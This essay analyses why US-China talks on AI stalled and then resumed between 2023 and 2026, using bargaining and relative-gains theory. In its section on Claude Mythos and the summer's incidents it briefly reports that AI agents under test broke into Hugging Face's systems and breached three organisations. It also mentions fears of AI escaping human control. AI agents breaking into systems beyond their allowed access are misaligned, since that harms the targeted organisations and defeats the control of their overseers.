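Washington and Beijing openly exchanged trade concessions in October 2025. Bessent expected China to postpone its rare earth controls and buy American soybeans, and said that Trump's threat of a 100 percent tariff was effectively gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China reach tentative trade deal at Asia summit* (2025). He said American export controls would not change. In a November 2026 speech, he discussed both the AI dialogue and a Board of Trade that would arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, The Straits Times reported.

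The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) noted that Taiwan also remained in dispute when the two presidents discussed AI at the White House in September. Having both issues on the agenda doesn't prove they were linked. That would require one government to offer or withhold something on AI in return for a move on Taiwan.

MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep such exchanges out of the AI talks. They opposed, for example, giving China better chips in return for limits on its open models. They preferred to have experts share testing methods and let each country then act for its own reasons. They cited as a model the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons, although neither made his policy depend on the other's. Their approach is close to what Keohane called harmony. It avoids a standoff because neither side has to concede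 anything, but it is unlikely to produce a joint pause, because each government would accept one only if the other did.

### Better terms or a dangerous rival

Hard bargaining can look like concern about relative gains, because in both cases a government complains that the other side is getting too much. Fearon distinguished the two by what the government fears. Relative gains block a deal when a state fears what its rival will do with the larger share and the two can find no safe division. He classed this, like cheating, as a commitment problem. In a bargaining problem, a state would be safe under either deal but wants the better one.

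The earlier example, in which war costs 3, contains both problems. Any payment from B between 0.4 and about 1.6 would have made the deal safe for A, while a larger one would have made A the attacker. The two could still spend years haggling over the amount within that range. Fearon therefore suspected that relative gains rarely block a deal unless a bargaining problem also keeps the states from finding a safe division.

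He also criticised studies that counted any worry about a partner's faster growth as evidence for the realist view. A government that wants its own high-technology firms to prosper may bargain hard without expecting anyone to threaten it. By this standard, the advisers who told Trump in 2025 that selling Blackwell chips would endanger national security were worried about relative gains, if they were sincere. China's demand for a larger say over global rules looks more like bargaining.

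### Hard bargaining or no acceptable deal

A stalled negotiation may also mean that no deal exists that both sides would prefer to the status quo, which game theorists call deadlock. Both explanations predict that nobody signs, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

Private records are the best source for judging whether a state is holding out for better terms. One study of American officials in the 1950s concluded that they preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get from the Soviet Union. Fearon disagreed, citing a 1955 memo in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. Dulles called the greater American potential a source of bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". He thought the race was costly but expected to get better terms by outlasting the Soviet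 Union.

The Global Times commentary of July 2026 made a similar argument, predicting that China would earn its proper place in shaping AI's rules and standards of access if it kept to its own path, according to Asia Times. A government holding out for better terms might say the same. But a newspaper may print such a prediction to encourage its readers, so an internal government memo making the same prediction would be much stronger evidence.

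A deadline that states can't move should produce concessions if they are only holding out, but none if they are deadlocked. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. Deadlines that the negotiators set themselves had achieved little. Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026, so neither lost much by waiting for the next meeting.

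Small improvements in an offer also help to distinguish a standoff from a deadlock, because they can end only a standoff. For advanced chips, the evidence points towards deadlock. If Washington will sell only chips well below its best, and Beijing will let its companies buy only chips close to the best, there may be no acceptable offer for either to wait for. The licences for older chips in 2025 show that Washington was willing to sell some products on certain terms, but it isn't clear that Beijing wanted them.

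The incident channel is harder to explain with Fearon's theory. Neither government stood to gain much more from one version of it than from another, so they should have agreed quickly. Going without a channel may have become more dangerous. MacCarthy and Schonander considered Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 the turning point in reviving the talks, though the announcement may have changed officials' beliefs about the danger rather than the danger itself. China may also have earlier withheld cooperation on AI risks to win concessions elsewhere. The discussion at the Geneva meeting in May 2024 drifted into politics and trade, but MacCarthy and Schonander blamed this on China sending diplomats to meet American technical experts, not on a bargaining tactic.

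## How these explanations can be told apart

Each of the four explanations can account for a government that refuses a deal one year and signs it the next. In the earlier example, State A might later accept the deal it had refused, either because k, its sensitivity to B's larger gain, has fallen from 3 to 1, or because c, the cost of a war, has risen from 3 to 6. An outsider who sees only the refusal and then the signature cannot tell which change occurred. This problem is called observational equivalence, which means that two explanations predict the same observed behaviour.

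Offering a different deal can sometimes show which explanation is right. Suppose the deal gives A 4 points and B 7. If k has fallen to 1, A signs, because its utility is 4 − 3 = 1. If c has risen to 6 instead, A refuses, because B would have 17 points to A's 14 and would do slightly better by attacking. B would win a war with probability 0.76 and expect 17.6 points from attacking, compared with 17 in peace. A small, lopsided deal that gives A 1 point and B 2.5 reverses the answers. If k is 1, A refuses, because its utility would be −0.5. If A worries only about war, it signs, because B would expect about 10 points from attacking and 12.5 from peace.

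| A's gain and B's gain | A's answer if k fell to 1 | A's answer if c rose to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 4 and 7 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 1 and 2.5 | Refuses | Accepts |

An envious state compares the gap with its own gain, while a frightened one considers how strong its rival will become. The example shows that we can tell the explanations apart by finding situations where they disagree, though real governments rarely get three versions of an offer and nobody knows their payoffs exactly. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* holds that evidence can't settle the dispute over relative gains because it is about which assumptions to make. That is true if we look only at the first row.

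### Finding out what a government wants

Nobody can see A's preferences or measure them directly. According to Frieden, an analyst can establish them by assuming them, observing them or deducing them from a theory.

Economists mostly assume what actors want, for example that every firm wants profit. Frieden thought this was harder in international politics, where scholars don't agree on what states want and a state has to deal with everything from trade to immigration and religion. Assumptions are safest on narrow questions. A debtor country presumably wants to repay as little as possible, and its creditors want as much as possible. It is fairly safe to assume that no government wants to lose control of its own AI models, but much less safe to assume how much growth or military power it would give up to reduce that risk. Whether it would agree to a joint pause may depend on how much it would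 give up.

Observation means inferring preferences from what governments and their officials do and say. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. Experts on both sides expressed concern about artificial general intelligence, an "intelligence explosion" (AI that rapidly improves itself), and systems that escape human control.

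Such statements show what people are prepared to say in public, but Frieden objects that people choose their public positions partly for the effect on others. German leaders made a great many peace offers before the Second World War, and it would be badly wrong to conclude from them that Germany wanted peace. A government willing to compromise may also sound stubborn to get better terms. An official might exaggerate his alarm about AI to slow a rival down, or hide it to protect his country's companies.

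Even sincere statements may fit several explanations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models self-interested states and argues that they have more room to cooperate as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. As evidence that expectations are shifting this way, it cites expert warnings, government actions and opinion surveys, including one in which about 60 percent of respondents supported a six-month pause in AI development. In the terms used here, that shift would be a change of belief. But people would also support a pause if they had always thought AI was dangerous and had come to care less about getting rich from it. The paper acknowledges that greater concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy.

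Analysts who rely on observation also risk the circular reasoning that worried Moravcsik. They may infer a government's preference from its bargaining and then use that preference to explain the same bargaining. Frieden thought private records and interviews were better sources, though historians usually don't get the records until decades later.

He preferred deduction, which uses a theory to predict what an actor wants from something easy to measure. In his deliberately crude example, the less profitable a firm is, the more it wants protection from imports. If its profits recover, it should lose interest in protection, and an analyst can check this without guessing at the managers' motives. A similar theory for AI might predict that a government is more eager to export chips when chipmaking provides a larger share of the country's income. The analyst would measure that share before looking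 at the export policy.

Few theories of this kind exist for whole nations. The analyst usually has to deduce what firms and groups want and then explain how those wants combine into a national preference, which is a lot of work. The deduction also rests on an assumption, in this case that firms want profit.

Frieden complained that scholars often skip all this. Some trace an outcome straight back to whoever benefited from it, or explain a change in relations between states by asserting that their preferences changed. Others attribute the outcome entirely to the setting. Two countries might keep their trade barriers because neither trusts the other to lower them, or because both want fewer imports. An account that explains a failed AI agreement as a prisoner's dilemma has the same gap unless it shows that both governments wanted the agreement.

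### The case for fixed tastes

Lake and Powell's method is to change one thing at a time. An analyst can keep the setting fixed and ask what happens when a state becomes much more aggressive, as Germany did under Hitler, or keep the states' aims fixed and change the setting. To explain why behaviour changed over time, Lake and Powell looked first at the setting and at what the actors had learned, and turned to an unexplained change of preference only as a last resort.

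One of Lake and Powell's examples is the behaviour of the great powers before the two world wars. Before 1914 the powers bound themselves so tightly to their allies that they risked being dragged into one another's wars. In the 1930s they tried to leave the fighting to one another. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder explained the difference without assuming that the powers' goals had changed. They traced it to whether governments thought attack or defence had the advantage. Lake and Powell noted that James Morrow had criticised this account and offered another, which also held goals constant. Lake and Powell's rule can therefore exclude an easy appeal to changed goals and still leave several serious explanations.

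The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the idea much further. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Latin for "there is no arguing about tastes", they proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. On this view, an economist who concludes that people's tastes changed has given up too early and should keep looking for a change in incomes or prices, including prices that aren't explicitly stated.

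For example, people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker supposed that people want the enjoyment of music, which they produce from listening time and skill, and that past listening builds the skill. If a beginner needs two hours to get as much enjoyment as an experienced listener gets in one, experience halves the time needed for the same enjoyment. She therefore consumes more of it, although her tastes haven't changed.

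Something similar could happen between governments. After officials have run an incident channel for a few years, they know whom to call and how to read the other side's reports, so their next agreement takes less effort. An outsider might mistake this for growing goodwill between the two governments.

Stigler and Becker admitted that they could not prove their thesis directly, because it was an assertion about the world and not a proposition in logic. They asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations were. This is a reasonable defence of assuming fixed tastes as a working rule, but an analyst who makes that assumption can't later report it as a finding. He will always find some constraint that changed, just as his opponent will always find a new preference, and skill at enjoying music is no easier to observe than a taste for it. If he applied the rule strictly to Germany in 1933,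 he would look for something that had made conquest easier and overlook the change in aims that Hitler brought.

Both sides can avoid this by saying in advance what should have changed, and when. Fearon listed several developments that can open up deals that states did not want before. Governments may learn from new scientific research what they could gain, as with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A party more committed to free trade may take power, or a new technology such as satellites may make it possible to monitor arms treaties. These correspond roughly to changes in beliefs, preferences and constraints, and each can be observed outside the negotiation, through published research, an election or a rocket launch.

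### Four comparisons

The table shows what each explanation predicts when the leader, the setting, the issue or the partner changes. The last column lists the problem most likely to spoil each comparison.

| Comparison | Preferences | Relative gains and cost of conflict | Monitoring and enforcement | Holding out for terms | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leader, unchanged setting | Policy changes soon after the leader takes office | No change | No change | No change | The new leader also has different beliefs |
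| Same leader, changed setting | No change | More willing when conflict costs more or a lead is less useful | More willing when cheating is easier to detect or punish | Settles sooner when having no deal costs more | The same event changes beliefs and domestic politics |
| Same government, two issues at once | More willing on every issue that serves the new aim | Refuses where the rival could turn its gains into power | Refuses where cheating is tempting and hard to see | Stalls where the terms will last and each side has a different favourite | Different ministries and lobbies control the two issues |
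| Same government, two partners | More willing with both | Warier of the partner that could use its gains against it | Warier of the partner it cannot inspect or punish | Holds out longer against the partner it needs less | Friendly partners are usually also less dangerous and easier to inspect |

Close elections provide the best evidence about the effect of new leaders. If a candidate wins by a fraction of a percent, the outside world would have been much the same had she lost, so an abrupt change of policy probably came from her and the people around her. The change may reflect her beliefs about the dangers of AI or her priorities, and her response to new information can help distinguish the two. A president who opposes a joint pause because she thinks AI is harmless would be expected to reconsider after a serious accident, while one who accepts the danger for the sake of winning would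 not.

When the leader stays the same but the setting changes, the timing of a shift and the kind of deal it affects help identify the cause. A new inspection method should help only the agreements it can police. Satellites helped monitor missiles in fixed silos but did much less for missiles on trucks, a difference that is hard to explain by a general improvement in relations. If a government becomes more favorable to every proposal at once, including those nobody can inspect, better monitoring is probably not the reason. A change that later reverses is even more informative. If a government withdraws from a deal when an inspection method stops working, its preferences may not have changed either when it joined or when it left.

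Comparing two issues at the same moment keeps the leader, the rival and the general mood constant. But the issues where a rival's gain is most dangerous also tend to be those where cheating is hardest to see. The weights of an advanced model (the numbers that make it work) are both valuable to a rival and easy to hide, so either explanation would fit a refusal to share control over them. Issues that raise mainly one of these problems make better tests. A limit on the number of large data centres would be fairly easy to check but could lock in one side's lead, so it should fail if relative gains are the main obstacle and succeed if cheating is. A promise to share research on making models more reliable would do little for a rival's military strength, but neither side could tell what the other had kept to itself. If each side is tempted to keep its best work, that promise should fail because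 of cheating rather than relative gains.

A government that treats an ally more generously than a rival might fear the rival's strength, doubt its honesty or simply like it less, so comparing the two doesn't show which explanation is right. Grieco's formula doesn't help, because he expected k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, to be higher towards a rival. A powerful friend or a weak enemy is more informative, because the explanations predict different treatment. Japan in the 1990s may be an example. By some accounts, it guarded its relative position more jealously against the United States, its main military ally, than against China, to which it was the largest aid donor. If so, military danger was not its main concern.

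### Tests from the history of trade

Scholars have tested the importance of relative gains mostly on trade, where records are plentiful. In *Cooperation among Nations*, Grieco (1990) compared the same governments on several issues, using the codes on barriers other than tariffs that the Tokyo Round of trade talks had produced in the 1970s. The codes' subjects included technical standards, import licences, customs valuation, government purchasing and subsidies (Grey, *The GATT "Codes" on "Non-Tariff Measures"*). Grieco examined how governments complied with the codes, settled disputes and wrote further rules from 1980 to 1987, and asked whether realism or institutionalism explained the results better.

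This was a favourable setting for institutionalists because the main participants were rich countries that met constantly, had formal rules and expected to go on trading for decades. If cheating were the only serious obstacle, these countries should have cooperated well in every area. Grieco concluded that realism explained the results better than institutionalism did.

The codes are a small sample, and they differed in more than how they distributed gains. A code on government purchasing threatens firms that depend on state contracts, and those firms lobby. Many of the participants were also military allies. Nobody seriously expected the United States to use its gains from customs valuation to fight a war with Western Europe, so Powell's account of relative gains would predict little concern. The wider fears that Grieco had in mind would fit better, but evidence of them is hard to tell from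 evidence of ordinary hard bargaining, which was Fearon's complaint about such studies.

Baldwin and Clarke's *Game Modelling the Tokyo Round of Tariff Negotiations* applies a different model to the same talks. It uses actual trade and tariff data for the United States and the European Community, and assumes that each tried only to minimize its own welfare losses. It compares the game's results with the original tariffs and with those the negotiators agreed, and finds that such a model may track the negotiators' decisions closely, although it has no term for the other side's gain. Grieco studied codes rather than tariffs, so both studies could be right. Still, an analyst who began with Grieco's conclusion might have seen a concern for relative gains in the tariff cuts too, where a simpler assumption is enough.

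Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) held the government and the partner constant by comparing American responses to Japanese industrial policy in three industries: fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Concern about Japan's relative gains shaped American policy on aircraft and satellites, but much less on television, where officials who disliked government direction of industry had more influence. This is fairly good evidence that k is not a fixed attitude towards Japan, since a fixed attitude should have shown up in all three.

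It is weaker evidence about what the Americans feared. The aircraft dispute concerned the FSX, a fighter the two countries were to develop together. Japan wanted to build its own military aircraft instead of importing American ones, so American manufacturers stood to lose sales whether or not Japan ever became a threat. Porges, a former lawyer at the Office of the US Trade Representative, identified 1989 as the year when "revisionist" views of the relationship with Japan became respectable in Washington. The Cold War was also ending, which made Japan less necessary as an ally. A harder line in those years could therefore reflect a new belief about Japan, the end of the Cold War or effective lobbying by the aircraft industry.

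Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield used many more partners. In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), they argued that trade frees resources a country can spend on its armed forces, which a government should welcome in an ally and fear in an adversary. They tested this on 80 years of trade between major powers, beginning in 1905. Allies traded significantly more with each other. The effect was large, and it was stronger when two superpowers dominated the world than when there were several great powers, as one would expect if relative gains matter less among many competitors.

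Statistical studies cover more cases than Grieco or Mastanduno could, but they don't remove the confounder in the last row of the table. Allies tend to have similar political systems and aims, which might cause both the alliance and the trade. In 1998, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Tressa Tabares re-examined trade among the major powers and found more of it between democracies and between states with similar interests, but no general effect of alliances. That result favours an explanation based on preferences. Even 80 years of data allow only a weak comparison between a world of several great powers and a world of two superpowers, because the change happened only once, around 1945, when the world also acquired nuclear weapons and new trade rules.

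Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) examined great powers that kept trading with states they might soon have to fight. Britain and Germany were important trading partners until the summer of 1914. The United States sold oil to Japan until the summer of 1941, four years after Japan had invaded much of China. If fear of a rival's gains governed trade, these sales should have stopped much earlier.

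A government may keep selling to a rival even if it fears that rival very much. Britain could expect other great powers in the market to take over any trade it gave up. Governments may also not have believed that war was coming. Stopping sales can be dangerous too, as when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States cut off its oil. Likewise, continued chip sales don't show that Washington is relaxed about China's progress, and a ban doesn't show that it has become more hostile.

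### Experiments on people

Survey experiments can randomly assign hypothetical rivals to people, which researchers cannot do with real governments. David Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice* (2002) asked participants to choose between policies that divided gains differently between their own country and another. Participants' concern for relative gains varied by situation and by person, which counts against the idea that everyone always seeks relative gains.

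Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim's *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017) reports a survey experiment that varied whether Americans and people in the partner country gained or lost from a trade policy. Some Americans, especially those who saw trade as a competition between nations, preferred a policy that helped their own country and hurt the other to one that helped both. The experiment described no military threat, so this preference looks much more like Grieco's k than Powell's c. It suggests that at least some voters dislike a foreigner's gain for its own sake.

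Even here the two explanations can be hard to separate. A respondent who reads "China" in a question may also assume that China is powerful, might cheat and could use its gains against Taiwan. Naming China then changes several things at once. To isolate the dislike of a rival's gain, the question would have to state that the rival cannot turn that gain into power, and the respondent would have to believe it.

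*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Because these features varied at random, the experiment could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

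Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred international to national regulation, but by only about a quarter as much. In the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, however, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compared this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position.

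That reading is plausible, and it would make relative gains the main explanation. But the experiment did not name a partner country, state what it would gain or mention whether anyone could check its compliance. Chinese and American respondents might have been thinking about a rival's lead, about cheating or about whether their own government would be good at the job. A simple fear of relative gains also does not easily explain why, across the seven countries together, support for international regulation was strongest for military AI, where a rival's gain should be most frightening. Perhaps people thought they had the most to lose there without common rules.

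A choice between national and international regulation is also a policy position rather than a preference. Still, the survey helps somewhat to separate beliefs from wants. People who saw AI as riskier put more weight on safety, while left-right ideology made no difference to the kind of regulation they chose. This fits an explanation based on beliefs, but the experiment measured respondents' fear of AI rather than assigning it, so fearful people may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

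The respondents were also not the people who negotiate. Lundgren and Tallberg looked separately at those with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs. This group cared less about putting safety first and preferred government authority more strongly than other respondents, but did not differ significantly on whether regulation should be national or international. These results are the study's closest evidence about elites, but well-paid professionals are not necessarily involved in national security policy.

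Repeated surveys could at least show whether beliefs change before policy does. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, asked people how far they agreed that international rules and cooperation help to secure peace, and whether their country needs a strong military to achieve anything in world politics. A single round of answers shows little about change, but if researchers asked the same people the same questions before and after a serious AI accident, they could see whether fear of AI, trust in agreements, or both had risen.

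An experiment could separate the explanations by describing a joint pause in AI development and varying the details at random. The partner could be an ally or a rival and could gain a little or a lot more than the respondent's country. It could face either guaranteed retaliation or none for exploiting its lead. Inspectors could need a month or a year to discover cheating. Respondents who object to the partner's larger gain only when it could exploit that gain safely are afraid of its strength. Those who object in every version dislike the gain itself. Those who respond to faster inspection, but not to the size of the gain or the threat of retaliation, are worried about cheating. Former officials would make better subjects than the public, but they are harder to recruit in large numbers.

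The trade tests are most useful as evidence against the idea that sensitivity to a partner's gains is a fixed trait, because American policy towards the same partner differed between industries. They are much worse at distinguishing fear of a partner's strength from fear of its dishonesty, since a hostile great power usually gives cause for both. They also lack an independent measure of what a government wanted before and after its policy changed, so an analyst can show that the policy changed after the setting did, but can't rule out that the leader also changed his mind.

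## Talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

Trump was president both while Washington and Beijing held no official AI talks and when the talks resumed, and Xi led China throughout. We can therefore compare two policies under the same leaders. The table lists the main meetings.

| Meeting | US president | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Biden | Agreement to hold government talks |
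| Geneva, May 2024 (officials only) | Biden | One round of talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Busan, October 2025 | Trump | No formal talks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump | Agreement to hold government talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump | Unwritten understanding on military decisions, according to Bessent |

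### From Woodside to Busan

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, mainly to discuss military uses. MacCarthy and Schonander noted that Tarun Chhabra, a White House special assistant, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team of technical experts. The Chinese delegation complained about American export controls, and no second round followed.

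In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, traces this statement to the Geneva talks. It also reports that the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after Geneva. Trump prolonged this gap, but it began under Biden, who was president for its first eight months.

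The two governments spent much of 2025 in a trade war that briefly pushed tariffs above 100 percent. At Busan, in South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 percent, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese promises that include effectively ending export controls on rare earths and no longer retaliating against American chip makers. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported that Washington had delayed until November 2026 a new export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms.

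The presidents may still have discussed AI privately. After they met in Busan, Trump claimed that he and Xi had talked about it "quite a bit", in remarks reproduced in The Zambian Observer's *TRUMP*. This is weak evidence, because he added that they talked about everything quite a bit.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Shortly before the visit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

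The two governments gave different accounts of what the summit achieved on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. Yet Bessent called the planned AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements, and said they were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of developing AI and improving its governance, and did not mention non-state actors. The two governments had again agreed to talk about AI, as Biden and Xi had at Woodside.

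Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but in mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander still called the dialogue "proposed". On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss AI, trade and critical minerals. The next day, Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

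Trump then posted that he and China both wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". At the White House on 24 September, however, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports that Xi also wanted them to combine their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other.

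The White House then announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits that would next meet by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. However, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

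The two governments did not quite agree on a name for the dialogue either. Bessent had called it the US-China AI Dialogue, but by the end of the week the White House was calling it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both countries had adopted the term. China's spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi again called for human control and for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military AI. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews'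 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. The first requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the second bars AI from acting on its own in "major military actions". A drone that picked a minor target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither version appears in any written statement released after the talks, so outsiders can't check which one Xi accepted. This understanding may be what Trump meant by the "joint guardrails" he announced the same day as Bessent's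 statement.

As of late November 2026, the presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce there, and did not mention any further AI agreement.

### One president, two policies

Trump agreed to revive the AI talks 16 months into his second term, so a change of president can't explain the revival. Biden's government held only one round of talks, while Trump's agreed to a regular dialogue, which doesn't fit the view that Biden favoured cooperation with China and Trump opposed it.

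The administration's preferences could still have changed because influence shifted within it. The Los Angeles Times described Trump's team as divided over AI regulation, and credited Bessent's preference for modest, voluntary guardrails with shaping recent policy. Bessent led the September talks and announced the American proposal for notifications. His rise might explain why the government changed course even though the president hadn't changed his mind. To confirm this, we would need to know what Bessent wanted in 2025 and who stopped him from getting it.

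Trump's beliefs are a less likely cause, at least up to September, when he was still calling fear of an AI takeover a hoax. He could still accept the channel because it did not require American companies to slow down.

Domestic pressure could have had the same result. Lawmakers and AI executives urged Trump to seek a safety framework at the September summit. If he wanted to give them something without limiting AI, he would probably choose a hotline. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, thought a hotline was the most likely outcome because Trump had ruled out guardrails beforehand. The midterms came after the summit, and Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that the Republican losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

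The number of summits may also have mattered. Every AI agreement in the table came out of a leaders' meeting, and Trump and Xi met once in 2025 but three times by November 2026. Presidents who meet that often need something to announce, and a dialogue is easy to agree to. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, as saying that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy. He was talking about farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chip controls, but a hotline without firm obligations is fairly easy too. However, Busan was also a summit and did not revive the talks, so something else probably changed between October 2025 and May 2026.

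### Claude Mythos and the summer's incidents

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, about five weeks before the Beijing summit. The timing fits Bessent's concern about non-state actors, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software would be useful to criminals and terrorists. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing.

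But some influential Chinese figures had wanted talks before Mythos. In January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their AI dialogue. In February Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither spoke for the government, but their remarks suggest that Mythos made more difference in Washington than in Beijing. If an American memo from March turned out to plan AI talks for the summit, that would be evidence against Mythos as the cause of the talks. A memo from late April proposing them because of Mythos would support that explanation.

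Even a memo of the second kind would not show which explanation is right. Mythos could have convinced officials that they had underestimated the danger, which is a change of belief. It also made a new kind of attack possible, which is a change in the situation. And because the model was American, it may have convinced both governments that the United States was further ahead than they had thought, which affects relative gains.

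Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May 2026, so the incidents that summer came too late to explain why talks resumed. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

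The July break-ins may still have helped the dialogue gain a channel for incidents in September, although the idea predated them. On 12 May Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, had proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents, warning that a country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The break-ins made that danger easier to imagine and may have moved the proposal up the agenda. When Bessent presented the plan in September, however, he spoke only of common goals and common threats.

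There is a little evidence of growing concern in Beijing. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected increasing worry in China about whether either government could contain the technology. But an American official isn't an ideal source on what Chinese leaders believe, and Xi could also have called for human control because he wanted the United States to slow down. The final design of the channel may be better evidence. If the July incidents were the reason for the channel, it should cover escapes by companies' AI agents during tests as well as military accidents.

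### Whether a lead makes talking easier

In November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between keeping the lead and the military understanding, which he said had nothing to do with competition.

One could go further and argue that Washington can talk because it leads. If the United States is far ahead, China could learn how Americans test their models without getting much closer to overtaking them. The relative-gains account supports this argument for small exchanges, and it also predicts that Washington would reject limits that let China catch up. That is roughly what happened in September. Trump accepted the channel, but told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan. (Before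 the summit, he had claimed that China wanted to leave the technology where it was.)

The argument explains the timing much less well. The United States also led in 2025, so its lead can explain the revival of talks only if the lead changed. Mythos suggests that it grew, while the Global Times commentary of July 2026 suggested that Washington had lowered its ambitions because China had become stronger. Either change can explain why Washington became more willing to talk. If the lead grew, Washington could help a distant rival without risking its lead, and if it shrank, Washington could no longer expect to win. An analyst could test these accounts by choosing a measure of the lead, such as how many months Chinese developers take to match a new American model, and committing to one prediction of how it affects Washington's willingness to talk before looking at the talks.

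China's behaviour is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the state that gains less refuses the deal because it fears the stronger side. China is behind in AI by most accounts, but Xi asked for more cooperation than Trump would give. He told Trump that their competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match that one side had to lose. He may be sincere, but the country that is behind also has the most to gain from such a race. China's interest in limiting the leading country would fit Trump's interpretation, and its interest in human control would fit a fear of AI, but Xi's public statements don't distinguish between these motives.

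### Rare earths and the cost of a trade war

China's rare-earth controls probably made economic conflict more damaging to the United States in 2025. At Busan, the United States postponed its rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms, even though Bessent had said shortly before that export controls would not change. The pressure on the United States continued into 2026. In May China promised to address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and in September the United States was still pushing China for rare-earth magnets.

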